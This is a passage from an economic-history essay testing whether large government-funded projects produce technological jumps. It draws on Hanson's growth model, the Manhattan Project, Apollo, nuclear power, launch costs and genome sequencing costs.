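2. Investors receive iR, where R is the total return on the worst project that anyone funds and i is the fraction of it that investors keep. The rest goes to other people, for example to competitors who copy a new idea.
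3. The economy as a whole grows at σR, where σ is the fraction of capital devoted to making more capital. This growth equals g plus the growth rate of population, m.

Putting these together gives the return that projects must offer for people to save a fraction σ:

R = (ρ − m)/(i − σ)

The table uses Hanson's figures of 3% for ρ, 1.4% for m and one half for i. The second row is his estimate for 1995, and the other rows follow from the formula.

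| Fraction saved (σ) | Required return on the worst project (R) | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14.4% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

In the slow mode, at the top of the table, better investment opportunities mainly lead people to save more, and returns change little. In the fast mode, at the bottom, saving is already close to its limit of 50%, so growth depends on how productive the projects are. Between the second row and the last, saving rises by less than half while growth rises more than twentyfold.

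The economy enters the fast mode only if even the worst project that anyone funds earns a high enough return. At 14% growth, that project would have to return 32% a year, so a brilliant technology in one field is not enough. Hanson also argues that competition uses up most of the exceptional returns. Nobody owns the long-term right to develop a new kind of car or operating system, so rivals start as soon as the project looks barely worthwhile and spend heavily to be first. The project might have earned far more if everyone had waited.

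Bottlenecks are another obstacle. Production needs many inputs, including land, energy, machines, skilled people and legal permission, so after a huge improvement in one, the others soon become the limit. For example, Hanson argues that free electricity generation would at first have only a minor effect on the economy, because most of the price of electricity covers transporting it.

The model also requires population growth to stay below ρ, which was about twice the population growth rate at the time, and investors to keep less than the full return on their projects. If they kept all of it, saving could approach its limit only as consumption approached zero. Under these conditions, Hanson thought that no single technology was likely to cause very fast growth soon, but that all new technologies together might do so by about 2150.

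That date is a rough extrapolation. Hanson's growth figures for 1750 come from two countries, he chose the value of i somewhat arbitrarily, and he calculated past returns from the model instead of observing them. The argument about breadth holds up better and would apply even if funders never lost interest. It is weakest for a technology that could replace many inputs at once, since the bottleneck argument assumes the other inputs lag behind.

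### How politics starts and ends a surge

The spillovers that Hanson's fast mode requires also discourage private investors. An investor who keeps only half the return will turn down some projects that are worthwhile for society. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard cite the economist Richard Nelson, who argued in 1959 that firms spend too little on basic research because they cannot be sure of benefiting from it. This argument supports government funding at all times, so it does not explain why governments pay in surges.

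The Congressional Research Service finds that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme both responded to a perceived threat, had a single clear goal, and had the government as their customer. Because the government was the customer, neither project depended on finding other buyers.

A government customer can also supply the early market missing in Naik's argument. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan says Boeing's engineers considered a commercial jet airliner in the late 1940s but doubted that initial sales would cover the development costs. An Air Force contract for a refuelling tanker solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. As late as 1960, defence purchases made up almost 80% of semiconductor sales. These orders were large as well as lucrative, so they gave manufacturers a strong reason to cut costs, unlike sales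 to Naik's 30 rich enthusiasts.

Rivalry can release research money very quickly. *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) reports that the cost of a Moon landing at first put President Kennedy off, and he delayed his decision. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. In May, Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing. By July, Congress had authorised a space budget 60% larger than the one his predecessor had requested in January. The Second World War had a similar effect on a wider range of research. Gross and Sampat (2022) describe the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency that started work on atomic fission and dozens of other programmes. The government later dissolved the agency.

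A surge can end because the project succeeds. The Manhattan Project built its bomb, the war finished, and a civilian commission took over in 1946. Apollo's budget, however, peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Part of the decline was probably normal for a construction project, which spends less once it has built most of its equipment. Gisler and Sornette also point to the cost of the Vietnam War, a growing deficit, and a fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967. The landing then ended the race, which removed much of the remaining motive. President Nixon had little interest in paying for more, and NASA cancelled the last three missions.

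Apollo's funding was at risk throughout because Congress had to approve it every year. President Johnson later wrote that there had never been a national commitment to provide it. A private firm or a foundation can also withdraw its support, but a project that needs a new vote each year has many more chances to lose its funding.

Federal spending on energy research rose after the oil embargo of 1973. It fell in the 1980s as oil became cheaper and the threat faded, although the research had not achieved a clear success. In 1986 the government closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large projects that industry considered too risky. Energy research had several conflicting goals, and its products had to sell in an ordinary market. When oil prices rose again between 2004 and 2008, federal energy research did not receive a similar increase, so higher prices do not reliably trigger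 a surge in funding.

Gisler and Sornette think rivalry doesn't fully explain Apollo, because the Cold War continued after the program ended and Kennedy twice proposed a joint mission with the Soviets. They describe Apollo as a social bubble, in which enthusiastic people encouraged one another until they ignored risks and costs that would normally have stopped them. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard say the same of the Human Genome Project, where much of the pressure came from a race between public and private laboratories.

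This may explain why a surge grows larger than its original cause would justify, and why enthusiasm disappears so suddenly. The theory is hard to test because a bubble is easiest to recognise after it has burst. The opinion polls on Apollo also fit the theory poorly. By 1965 a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and only 16% wanted to increase it, yet Congress increased it again the following year. Gisler and Sornette count the two thirds who did not want cuts as positive, including those who wanted no change.

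### Whether wealth makes surges more frequent

Fixed costs become less of an obstacle as a society grows richer. If an economy grows by 3% a year, a project that would take 0.4% of its output today will take 0.1% in 47 years, provided the cost stays the same. More governments, firms and foundations can then afford it, and only one of them needs to agree to fund it. Human genome sequencing already had several funders, including American agencies, the British Wellcome Trust and the private company Celera.

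The effect on demand is less clear. A richer population has more people who can pay the high initial price of a new product, but also more people whose existing products are good enough, which is when Naik expects improvement to stall.

Political motives do not depend on wealth in any simple way. A rich country can be just as frightened of a rival as a poor one, and a war or a welfare programme can take priority over research even when the tax base is larger. Ruttan expected the military motive to weaken because American defence procurement had fallen to less than half its 1985 level and the armed forces had turned to shorter-term needs. He concluded that defence was unlikely to produce more revolutionary technologies without a major war, and that private firms lacked the patience to take its place.

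There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. *Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book, says the research is too casual to support the conclusions and covers only the United States after the Second World War. Ruttan's own examples include exceptions. Private firms initially developed electric power, and for three decades foundations and civilian science agencies paid for almost all the research that led to commercial biotechnology. He admits that in the mid-1970s he would have overlooked the internet and the commercial potential of artificial intelligence. Private spending on AI has since become an obvious test of his view.

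Even if motives stay constant, steady economic growth does not make surges come faster and faster when each project costs more than the last. Suppose that a society will spend at most a fixed share of its output on one project, and that each project costs twice as much as the one before. The Manhattan Project and Apollo give the first assumption some support, since both peaked at 0.4% of American output although Apollo cost more than four times as much in total. If the economy grows by 3% a year, a new project becomes affordable every 23 years, and at 6% every 12 years, but the surges are evenly spaced at either rate. For the intervals to keep shrinking, costs would have to rise by a smaller percentage each time or economic growth would have to keep accelerating. If Hanson is right, a project could accelerate growth only by raising the return on almost every other investment as well.

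## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the most famous evidence for the buy-in model. In both cases a government suddenly spent a great deal, people did something within a few years that nobody had done before, and the spending then fell. But the strong version of the model also predicts little progress before the funding and a stall after it, and whether that happened depends on which technology one measures.

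### Nuclear physics before the large budgets

Physicists made rapid progress in the 1930s with little money. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a history for the US Department of Energy, gives the sequence of discoveries. James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932. In 1934 Fermi began to bombard elements with neutrons and split uranium without realising it. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. By March 1940, American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a light form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. University laboratories did most of the American work on chain reactions and uranium separation in 1939 and 1940, mainly with money from private foundations.

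The federal government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. Early in 1941 the chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, and by May he had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. That July a British group, the MAUD Committee, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. These estimates did much to persuade the officials running American research to go ahead. By mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project was spending $100 million a month.

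Nuclear physics therefore advanced before anyone funded a large project. The prediction fits explosives better. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. But that slow progress was in chemistry, and no amount of funding for chemical explosives would have led to an atomic bomb.

### What $2 billion bought

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $4 billion a year. At its peak it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the peak in 1944. The Congressional Research Service puts it in 1946, which is hard to reconcile with Brookings' figure of $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, because that leaves only about $0.3 billion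 for 1946.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, divides up the spending to the end of 1945 as follows.

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 21% |
| Uranium and other raw materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

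Los Alamos and other research took less than 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending. About 73% of the total went on building plants and other one-off costs, and the rest on running them. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. Most of the money paid for applying a discovery that physicists had already made.

The experience of other countries is better evidence for buy-in than the American record alone. Scientists in Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union also worked on fission during the war. Gosling reports that Britain could not afford a full programme while it was fighting for survival, that shortages held back the Japanese research, and that the German government never managed a coherent strategy. Wellerstein thinks German physicists understood nearly as much as their rivals, but that Germany never came close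 to industrial production. By 1945, only the United States had paid for the factories and built a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, after building a large programme of its own.

Large spending was therefore probably necessary for a bomb in the 1940s. It is harder to say whether it would still have been necessary decades later, because reactors built for electricity produce plutonium anyway.

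### Several routes at once

The Manhattan Project paid for more than one way of making bomb fuel and more than one bomb design. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) attributes this to ignorance and lack of time. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of fuel a bomb needed. They said they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

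The leaders of the atomic bomb programme could not tell which method of producing fuel would work. James Conant, one of its scientific heads, warned that if they dropped some methods early, they might unknowingly keep a slower one. In May 1942 his committee recommended full production planning for all four methods it was considering.

*Technology Forecasting*, by Gwern, points out that such a goal fails only if every method fails. If four methods each have an independent 40% chance of success, at least one succeeds 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). A fifth method costs as much as each of the others but raises the figure only to 92%. Lenfle reports that economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, likewise found that the benefit of extra attempts falls quickly beyond three or four. These diminishing returns correspond to a λ below 1 in the growth equation.

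The project's backup approaches proved useful in 1944. By that spring, neither of the main methods of enriching uranium had reached the quality that a bomb needed. Los Alamos then received its first plutonium from a reactor, and the plutonium atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples. This ruled out plutonium for the project's main bomb design, a simple gun that fires one piece of fuel into another, because the chain reaction would have started before the pieces met. The gun design could still use uranium, but the project did not have enough uranium of the required quality.

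Two neglected methods rescued the project. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a backup design that uses conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. He also suggested thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate uranium isotopes, as a first step in enrichment. The government's uranium committee had rejected the method in 1940, but the Navy was still supporting research on it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant, which cost less than 1% of the project's total. Engineers eventually ran three enrichment methods in series.

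Each method made the others more useful, so the methods were not independent bets, unlike those in the calculation above. One of them was available only because a small research effort outside the project had continued without its funding.

### The size of the jump

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the Nagasaki bomb with earlier explosives by power per kilogram and finds that the bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. This means that explosives would have taken that long to become as powerful at their previous rate of exponential improvement. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still put the bomb more than 3,000 years ahead.

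The money may have had little to do with the size of the jump in explosive power, however. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that nuclear reactions typically involve about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of fuel. Even if people had spent only a little each year for centuries, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, suddenly, very powerful ones. One reader objected that much weaker bombs are possible, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of about ten tons of TNT. Another replied that even the Davy Crockett was much closer to other nuclear weapons than to TNT in power per kilogram.

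Grace calls her explanation speculative, but she argues convincingly that physics largely determined the size of the jump and that the project determined when it came. The funding brought it sooner, though nobody knows by how much. Lenfle thinks that without the wartime hurry the managers would probably have done more basic research first and finished years later.

On cost, AI Impacts finds no clear jump at all. The figures below are in 2014 dollars.

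| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, one more unit | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, including development | $111,000 |
| American plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

This evidence is weak. The cost of an early bomb comes from an anecdote, some of the 3,000 recent weapons may be refurbished old ones, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, adds that a nuclear bomb needs one aircraft, while the same explosive power from conventional bombs needs a fleet. If the table included aircraft and crews, the early atomic bomb would look much more cost-effective.

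Still, if the figures are roughly right, the cost of a nuclear explosion has fallen about fortyfold since 1946, after the Manhattan Project itself brought no clear saving. That fits the pattern of late improvement that AI Impacts proposed, and it counts against strong buy-in unless later funders paid for the improvement.

### Nuclear weapons after 1945

Later funders did pay, and the weapons kept improving. By Grace's figures, the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful in 1960. Explosive power therefore grew about 1,100-fold in fifteen years, doubling about every eighteen months.

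The hydrogen bomb made much of this possible. It uses a fission bomb to start a fusion reaction in light elements such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A small group at Los Alamos studied the idea throughout the war, although Oppenheimer did not expect the bomb to be ready in time. President Truman ordered a full effort in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. In 1952 the United States set off a device with the force of about ten million tons of TNT, roughly 500 times that of the first atomic bomb.

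The hydrogen bomb partly supports the buy-in model, because it depended on a new decision to fund it, which a rival prompted. But it also depended on the Manhattan Project, another funded effort, which had produced its trigger. These two jumps are too few to test whether the gaps between jumps shorten, since that requires at least three.

Nuclear weapons also can't show what happens when funding stops, because the US government kept funding them after the Manhattan Project closed. The American Institute of Physics (1998) reported a Brookings estimate that the United States spent at least $5.48 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. That is an average of nearly $98 billion a year, almost five times what the Manhattan Project had cost by August 1945. Much of this paid for missiles, bombers and defences rather than better warheads, so the total overstates the research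 budget.

Explosive power per kilogram has improved little since 1960, but not for lack of funds. Grace's figures for energy content imply that splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium would release about 17.5 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb reached about 0.03% of that limit, while the best weapon of 1960 reached 29%. Fusion fuel raises the limit severalfold, but not enough for another thousandfold improvement.

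The armed forces had also stopped asking for bigger explosions. According to NTI, a nuclear-risk non-profit, the total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked in 1960. The recent B61-12 bomb yields at most 50 kilotons and replaces a bomb that yielded up to 360. Explosive power levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve, but also because the military already had enough.

### Civil nuclear power

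Nuclear electricity, by contrast, seems to have stalled. The first power stations opened in the mid-1950s, and many countries built reactors quickly over the next three decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity then peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%.

Governments paid heavily to develop nuclear power. A Congressional Research Service report puts US federal spending on nuclear energy research, including fusion, at $51.6 billion in 2016 dollars between 1948 and 1977, about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. Without the wartime reactors and this postwar funding, nuclear power would probably have arrived later.

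But the end of the funding does not seem to have caused the slowdown. In the United States, orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, while total federal spending on energy research kept rising until 1980. Construction costs were rising, electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and regulation was getting stricter. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then increased public opposition. Utilities stopped buying reactors, as Naik's customers stop buying bigger disks, and the research budget fell afterwards.

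France and South Korea kept building reactors after American orders had stopped, so a technical limit is unlikely to explain why reactors stopped spreading elsewhere. In some countries, people did not want to pay for them. This stall in use gives the buy-in model some support only if ordinary purchases count as buy-in, and that definition is so broad that almost nothing could refute the model.

### Apollo's budget and results

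Apollo fits the predicted pattern better. It cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and a third of that paid for the Saturn V rocket. NASA's budget for Apollo rose from $160 million in fiscal year 1962 to $2.3 billion in 1964 and peaked at $3.0 billion in 1966. It then fell to $2.0 billion in 1969 and $77 million in 1973. At its peak, Apollo took two thirds of NASA's funds and 2.2% of all federal spending, more than twice the Manhattan Project's highest share.

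When Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes and did not reach orbit. Eight years later, two Americans walked on the Moon. Twelve people had walked there by the end of the sixth and last landing mission in December 1972.

Spaceflight had also advanced before Apollo, however. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961, using rockets developed from military missiles. A defender of strong buy-in can fairly reply that the missile programmes were large projects too, but this makes the first prediction hard to test, because every period of progress then counts as part of some large project.

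The clearest stall in either case came after Apollo. Nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than fifty years after December 1972. Lost funding directly caused this, since the government cancelled three missions even though it had already built some of the rockets.

The United States kept its ability to build atomic bombs but not its ability to land people on the Moon, partly because the two projects spent their money on different things. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into plants that could keep producing fuel for bombs. After that, another bomb cost perhaps $25 million in the money of the time, about 1% of what the project had spent. Each Saturn V flew only once, so every further landing needed a new rocket and a new spacecraft. A government that lost interest in the Moon could save a great deal by stopping, but it had a strong reason to keep using bomb plants it had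 already paid for.

### Unused and lost capabilities

The number of Moon landings measures activity rather than technological capability. A country that has stopped landing on the Moon may still have the capability and could land again fairly soon, for roughly the price of one more mission, or it may have lost the capability and would have to develop much of it again.

In 1973 the United States had stopped flying to the Moon but could still do it, since it had spare rockets and most of the people who knew how to fly them. Over the following years it gradually lost that ability. NASA had closed the Saturn V production line, suppliers moved on to other products, and engineers retired. The drawings survived, but drawings leave out much of what skilled workers know about making a part that works.

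The simplest way to add such losses to the growth equation is to subtract a constant fraction of the technology each year:

A′ = δ I^λ A^φ − dA

Here d is the rate at which unused skills, equipment and supply chains disappear. Without funding, the technology in this model declines instead of standing still. If d is 5% a year, half of it is gone after about 14 years. The model fits a specialised system such as a Moon rocket better than general knowledge. Engineers did not forget orbital mechanics after 1972, and their computers and materials improved enormously.

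NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return people to the Moon, gives a rough idea of how much disappeared. It sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in November 2022, and NASA scheduled the first crewed flight, also without a landing, for 2026. As of October 2026, Artemis has not landed anyone. NASA's inspector general projected in 2021 that the programme would cost $93 billion over the fourteen fiscal years from 2012 to 2025. Apollo cost somewhat more after inflation, also over fourteen fiscal years, and landed people on the Moon six times.

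If the United States had merely stopped using its old capability, returning to the Moon should have been much cheaper than the first visit. The comparison therefore suggests a real loss, but somewhat exaggerates it, because NASA now accepts less risk to astronauts, Congress has spread the money more evenly, and the plans have changed several times. Some of the delay comes from Artemis's funding and management rather than from forgotten knowledge.

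### The price of reaching orbit

Launch cost is a better measure of the technology than the number of people on the Moon, because it does not depend on whether anyone wants to go there. The approximate figures below divide the cost of a flight by the rocket's maximum load to low Earth orbit.

| Rocket | Period of use | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1967–1973 | $20,000 |
| Space Shuttle | 1981–2011 | $55,000 |
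| Falcon 9 | since 2010 | $2,700 |

The Saturn V figure is Apollo's spending on the rocket, in 2008 dollars, divided by the thirteen that flew, so it includes development. The Shuttle figure assumes an average cost of about $1.5 billion a flight, and the Falcon 9 figure is the $62 million price SpaceX advertised in 2018. These are different kinds of cost in dollars of different years, so only large differences between them mean much.

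Continued funding does not guarantee progress if it goes to a design that does not work as intended. Launch costs did not fall for about forty years after Apollo, even though the government kept funding spaceflight. NASA designed the Shuttle to make spaceflight cheap by reusing most of the vehicle, and flew it for thirty years. But the Shuttle needed long, expensive repairs between flights and flew far less often than NASA had planned.

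Launch prices fell with the Falcon 9. SpaceX lands and reuses the rocket's first stage, and first reflew one in 2017. The advertised price of a launch was already about the same before that, so cheaper manufacturing explains much of the fall. Reuse has probably reduced the company's own costs further.

The Falcon 9 fits poorly with strong buy-in, because it was developed without a project on the scale of Apollo. NASA contributed about $400 million to the development of the rocket and its cargo capsule, less than half a percent of Apollo's cost. It also ordered cargo flights to the International Space Station, so a government was an important early customer, as in Ruttan's examples. Private investors and commercial customers paid for much of the rest. SpaceX also relied on decades of public research in rocketry, some of it from Apollo, which is consistent with a weaker claim that large projects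 help make cheap improvements possible many years later.

### Money without a defined goal

Some critics doubt that either project is good evidence of what money can do elsewhere. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue that the bomb builders had advantages that a large budget cannot supply. They had about half a century of atomic physics to draw on and a clear engineering problem with an unmistakable test of success. Many of Europe's best physicists had recently fled to the United States, and fear of a German bomb kept everyone working towards the same end. Martin and Halina are objecting to proposals for a similar programme in artificial intelligence, but their argument applies to any field in which people do not yet know what to build.

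Levin and Maas argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that even if the American government had devoted 4% or 40% of national output to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet discovered fission or divided the work into problems such as enrichment and metallurgy. Levin and Maas say such a problem has a small "surface area", meaning few people can usefully work on it at once. In the growth equation, λ would have been close to zero in 1932 and much higher by 1942.

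Their example of a premature programme is the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the American military's research agency. It spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 pursuing something like general machine intelligence. In their view, DARPA had a very primitive understanding of what this would take and wrongly believed that an engineering effort could achieve it.

A larger example is federal energy research, which had several conflicting goals. It cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008, more than Apollo, and averaged $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo. But its weaker results do not show how much a clear goal matters, because its products also needed private buyers and, even at its peak, the programme took only a quarter of Apollo's share of national output.

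The science behind the atomic bomb was still incomplete in 1942. The project's leaders did not know the critical mass to within a factor of ten, chemists had seen plutonium only in tiny amounts, and nobody had shown that implosion was possible. But they had sound principles and a list of problems to solve. A crash programme can apparently find many missing answers along the way if its staff know which questions to ask.

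The objection also weakens the general case for buy-in. Governments started both projects when experts thought success was within reach. If funders tend to choose such moments, technological jumps will follow large projects even when the projects speed up those jumps by only a few years. An estimate of what a large project usually adds would also have to include projects that were started too early, which few people remember.

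## The Human Genome Project and the cost of sequencing

The Human Genome Project ended in April 2003, but the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), one of the agencies that ran it, kept recording the cost of sequencing DNA for nineteen more years. Sequencing is therefore a better test of what happens after a large project ends than the atomic bomb, which the American government never stopped funding. The cost fell fastest between 2007 and 2012, after the project had ended, which fits poorly with the buy-in model.

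### What the project did

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases, and one copy of the human genome contains about three billion of them. The Human Genome Project mainly aimed to read them all in order. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and involved 20 universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Researchers also mapped the chromosomes, sequenced smaller genomes such as those of yeast and the fruit fly, and studied the ethics of genetic information.

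Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* reports that the first estimate of the project's cost, in 1985, was about $100 million, and that the estimate had risen to $3 billion by 1988. The American share eventually came to $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and the project finished two years early. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* shows American funding rising from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, when Congress also finished doubling the whole health research budget.

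The Human Genome Project was small compared with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Levin and Maas estimate that it cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars. They calculate that a programme using the same share of American output as the other two did at their peaks would cost about $80 billion a year, 200 times as much.

Sequencing took only part of the Human Genome Project's money. NHGRI estimates that the first draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that turning it into a finished sequence cost another $150 million. With mapping and other preparation included, the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

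The project used a method that Frederick Sanger invented in 1977. A chemist copies a fragment of DNA many times in a mixture that includes a few altered bases, which end a copy wherever they attach. This produces copies of every possible length. Sorting them by length and noting the last base of each gives the sequence. In the automated version, each type of altered base carries a dye of a different colour, and a machine reads the colours as the copies pass through a thin tube.

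Each read covered only about 500 bases, so researchers had to break up the genome, read every part several times and join the reads where they overlapped. Collins and Fink's *The Human Genome Project* describes how machines and robots reduced the time and cost of repetitive steps. The laboratories produced the draft, which covered about 90% of the genome, in 15 months from April 1999. The 2003 version covered 92%, and another group filled the remaining gaps in 2022.

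### Competition from Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new private company, soon named Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome within three years for roughly $200–300 million. Its parent company made the automated machines that both Celera and the public project came to use. Scientists on the public project first mapped large pieces of the genome to learn roughly where each fragment belonged. Celera planned to skip this stage, break up the whole genome at once and use computers to reassemble the fragments.

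NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres then rose from about $71 million in 1998 to $130 million in 1999, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. The project had already intended to expand sequencing, so not all of the increase was due to Celera. But the rivalry probably brought the draft forward. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* says the public draft was ready a year early, in June 2000, when President Clinton announced it together with Celera's draft.

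Celera was itself a large project with a stated goal, which fits the buy-in model. However, private investors could consider funding it only because sequencing had already become so much cheaper. Celera also used the public project's freely available data, so its budget does not show what the work would have cost without public funding.

### The cost of a genome since 2001

NHGRI calculates its cost per genome rather than reporting what any particular genome cost to sequence. It multiplies the cost of sequencing a million bases by 3,000, the approximate size of the genome in millions of bases, and then by the number of times each base has to be read. In October 2007, for example, a million bases cost $397 and each base had to be read six times, which gives $7.1 million. Newer machines produce shorter reads, so since April 2008 NHGRI has assumed that each base has to be read thirty times.

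The table uses Wetterstrand and LoTempio's data. Their costs per genome after 2015 do not match their costs per million bases, so the 2022 figure here comes from the costs per million bases.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall in cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – March 2003 | $95.3 million | $53.8 million | 32% a year | 22 months |
| March 2003 – Oct 2007 | $53.8 million | $7.1 million | 36% a year | 19 months |
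| Oct 2007 – Jan 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 80% a year | 5 months |
| Jan 2012 – April 2015 | $7,700 | $4,200 | 17% a year | 45 months |
| April – Oct 2015 | $4,200 | $1,250 | 70% in six months | – |
| Oct 2015 – May 2022 | $1,250 | about $540 | 12% a year | 65 months |

Between September 2001 and October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by an average of 35% a year. It then dropped to $3.1 million by January 2008, as the centres switched to a new generation of machines. From October 2007 to 2022 it fell by an average of 48% a year. NHGRI compares its figures with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every two years. If the cost had halved every two years, it would have fallen by 29% a year, and a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in 2022.

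The new machines fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface and read them all at the same time, one base after another. *Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome* dates the first, from 454 Life Sciences, to 2005 and the second, from Solexa (later part of Illumina), to 2006. NHGRI did not include such machines in its cost figures until 2008, so the drop that year looks more sudden than it was. Even so, the cost fell by an average of 67% a year from January 2005 to January 2012.

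Greenleaf and Sidow (2014) say in *The future of sequencing* that the cost per base fell more than a millionfold in about 12 years, an improvement they call unprecedented for any technology. In NHGRI's figures, the cost fell roughly 130,000-fold between September 2001 and January 2014, which is still far faster than Moore's law.

### No stall in 2003

NHGRI's cost series begins only in 2001, so it cannot properly show whether the project caused a jump. Two estimates allow a rough comparison. In 1988 planners put the cost at $1–2 per base, and by 2003 NHGRI thought a second reference genome would cost about $50 million, or less than two cents per base. If these figures are comparable, the cost fell by about a quarter each year, but there is no matching series from before the project to show whether that was unusual.

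The evidence against a stall is much clearer. Between the end of the project and October 2007, the centres still used Sanger's method, and costs fell slightly faster than they had in the project's last eighteen months. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say NHGRI expected further savings as the centres gained experience, the same effect that produces learning curves in other technologies. The much faster fall after 2007 came from a different method. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that the fastest improvement tends to follow the first version of a technology.

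NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002 and was down to about $110 million in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. Between October 2007 and January 2012, the total amount of DNA the centres had sequenced since reporting began grew a thousandfold.

### The slowdown after 2012

Costs eventually fell more slowly. Between January 2012 and April 2015, they fell at a rate that would take nearly four years to halve them. The end of public grants for better methods cannot have started this slowdown, because the grants continued during it. Fierce Healthcare's *NIH grants focus on tech creation to improve gene sequencing* reports awards of $18.7 million in 2012, and NHGRI announced another $14.5 million in 2014.

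Weaker competition may have contributed. Illumina's machines had become so dominant that NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the company's two main rivals at the start of 2013. The easiest savings may also have been made by then, although the sharp fall in 2015 shows that costs could still drop.

That fall came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of ten machines that used much the same chemistry as before on a larger scale. Illumina had announced it in January 2014 as the arrival of the $1,000 genome. Bio-IT World's *2014's Turning Points in Genomics* (2015) points out that the system cost $10 million, and that electricity and technicians' wages almost certainly took the cost of a genome past $1,000. Most early customers also struggled to find enough samples to sequence. This resembles Naik's problem of the missing next group of buyers, since the machines were cheap to use only for people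 who wanted a great many genomes.

Cost per genome also doesn't measure improvements in quality. An Illumina machine reads about 150 bases at a time, whereas a machine from Oxford Nanopore Technologies can read 150,000, though less accurately. Long reads cost more but can cover repetitive stretches of DNA that researchers cannot place using short reads. Some of the progress of the 2010s was therefore in which parts of the genome researchers could sequence.

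NHGRI's published data on sequencing costs end in 2022. Our World in Data's *About this data* (2026) still used a copy from November 2023. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single series will replace the NHGRI data, because so many companies and laboratories now use different methods.

More recent figures are mostly prices. *Sequencing Costs*, a personal guide for researchers, gives $3 per billion bases as achievable on most advanced machines in August 2025. That comes to $270 for a genome read thirty times, excluding sample preparation. Earlier in 2025, Ultima Genomics, a competitor of Illumina, advertised an $80 genome, and Roche presented a new sequencing method that it planned to sell from 2026. These prices suggest that sequencing is still getting cheaper, but they leave out some of the labour and overheads in NHGRI's figures, so they do not show whether the fall in cost has sped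 up again.

### Cheap sequencing and medical benefit

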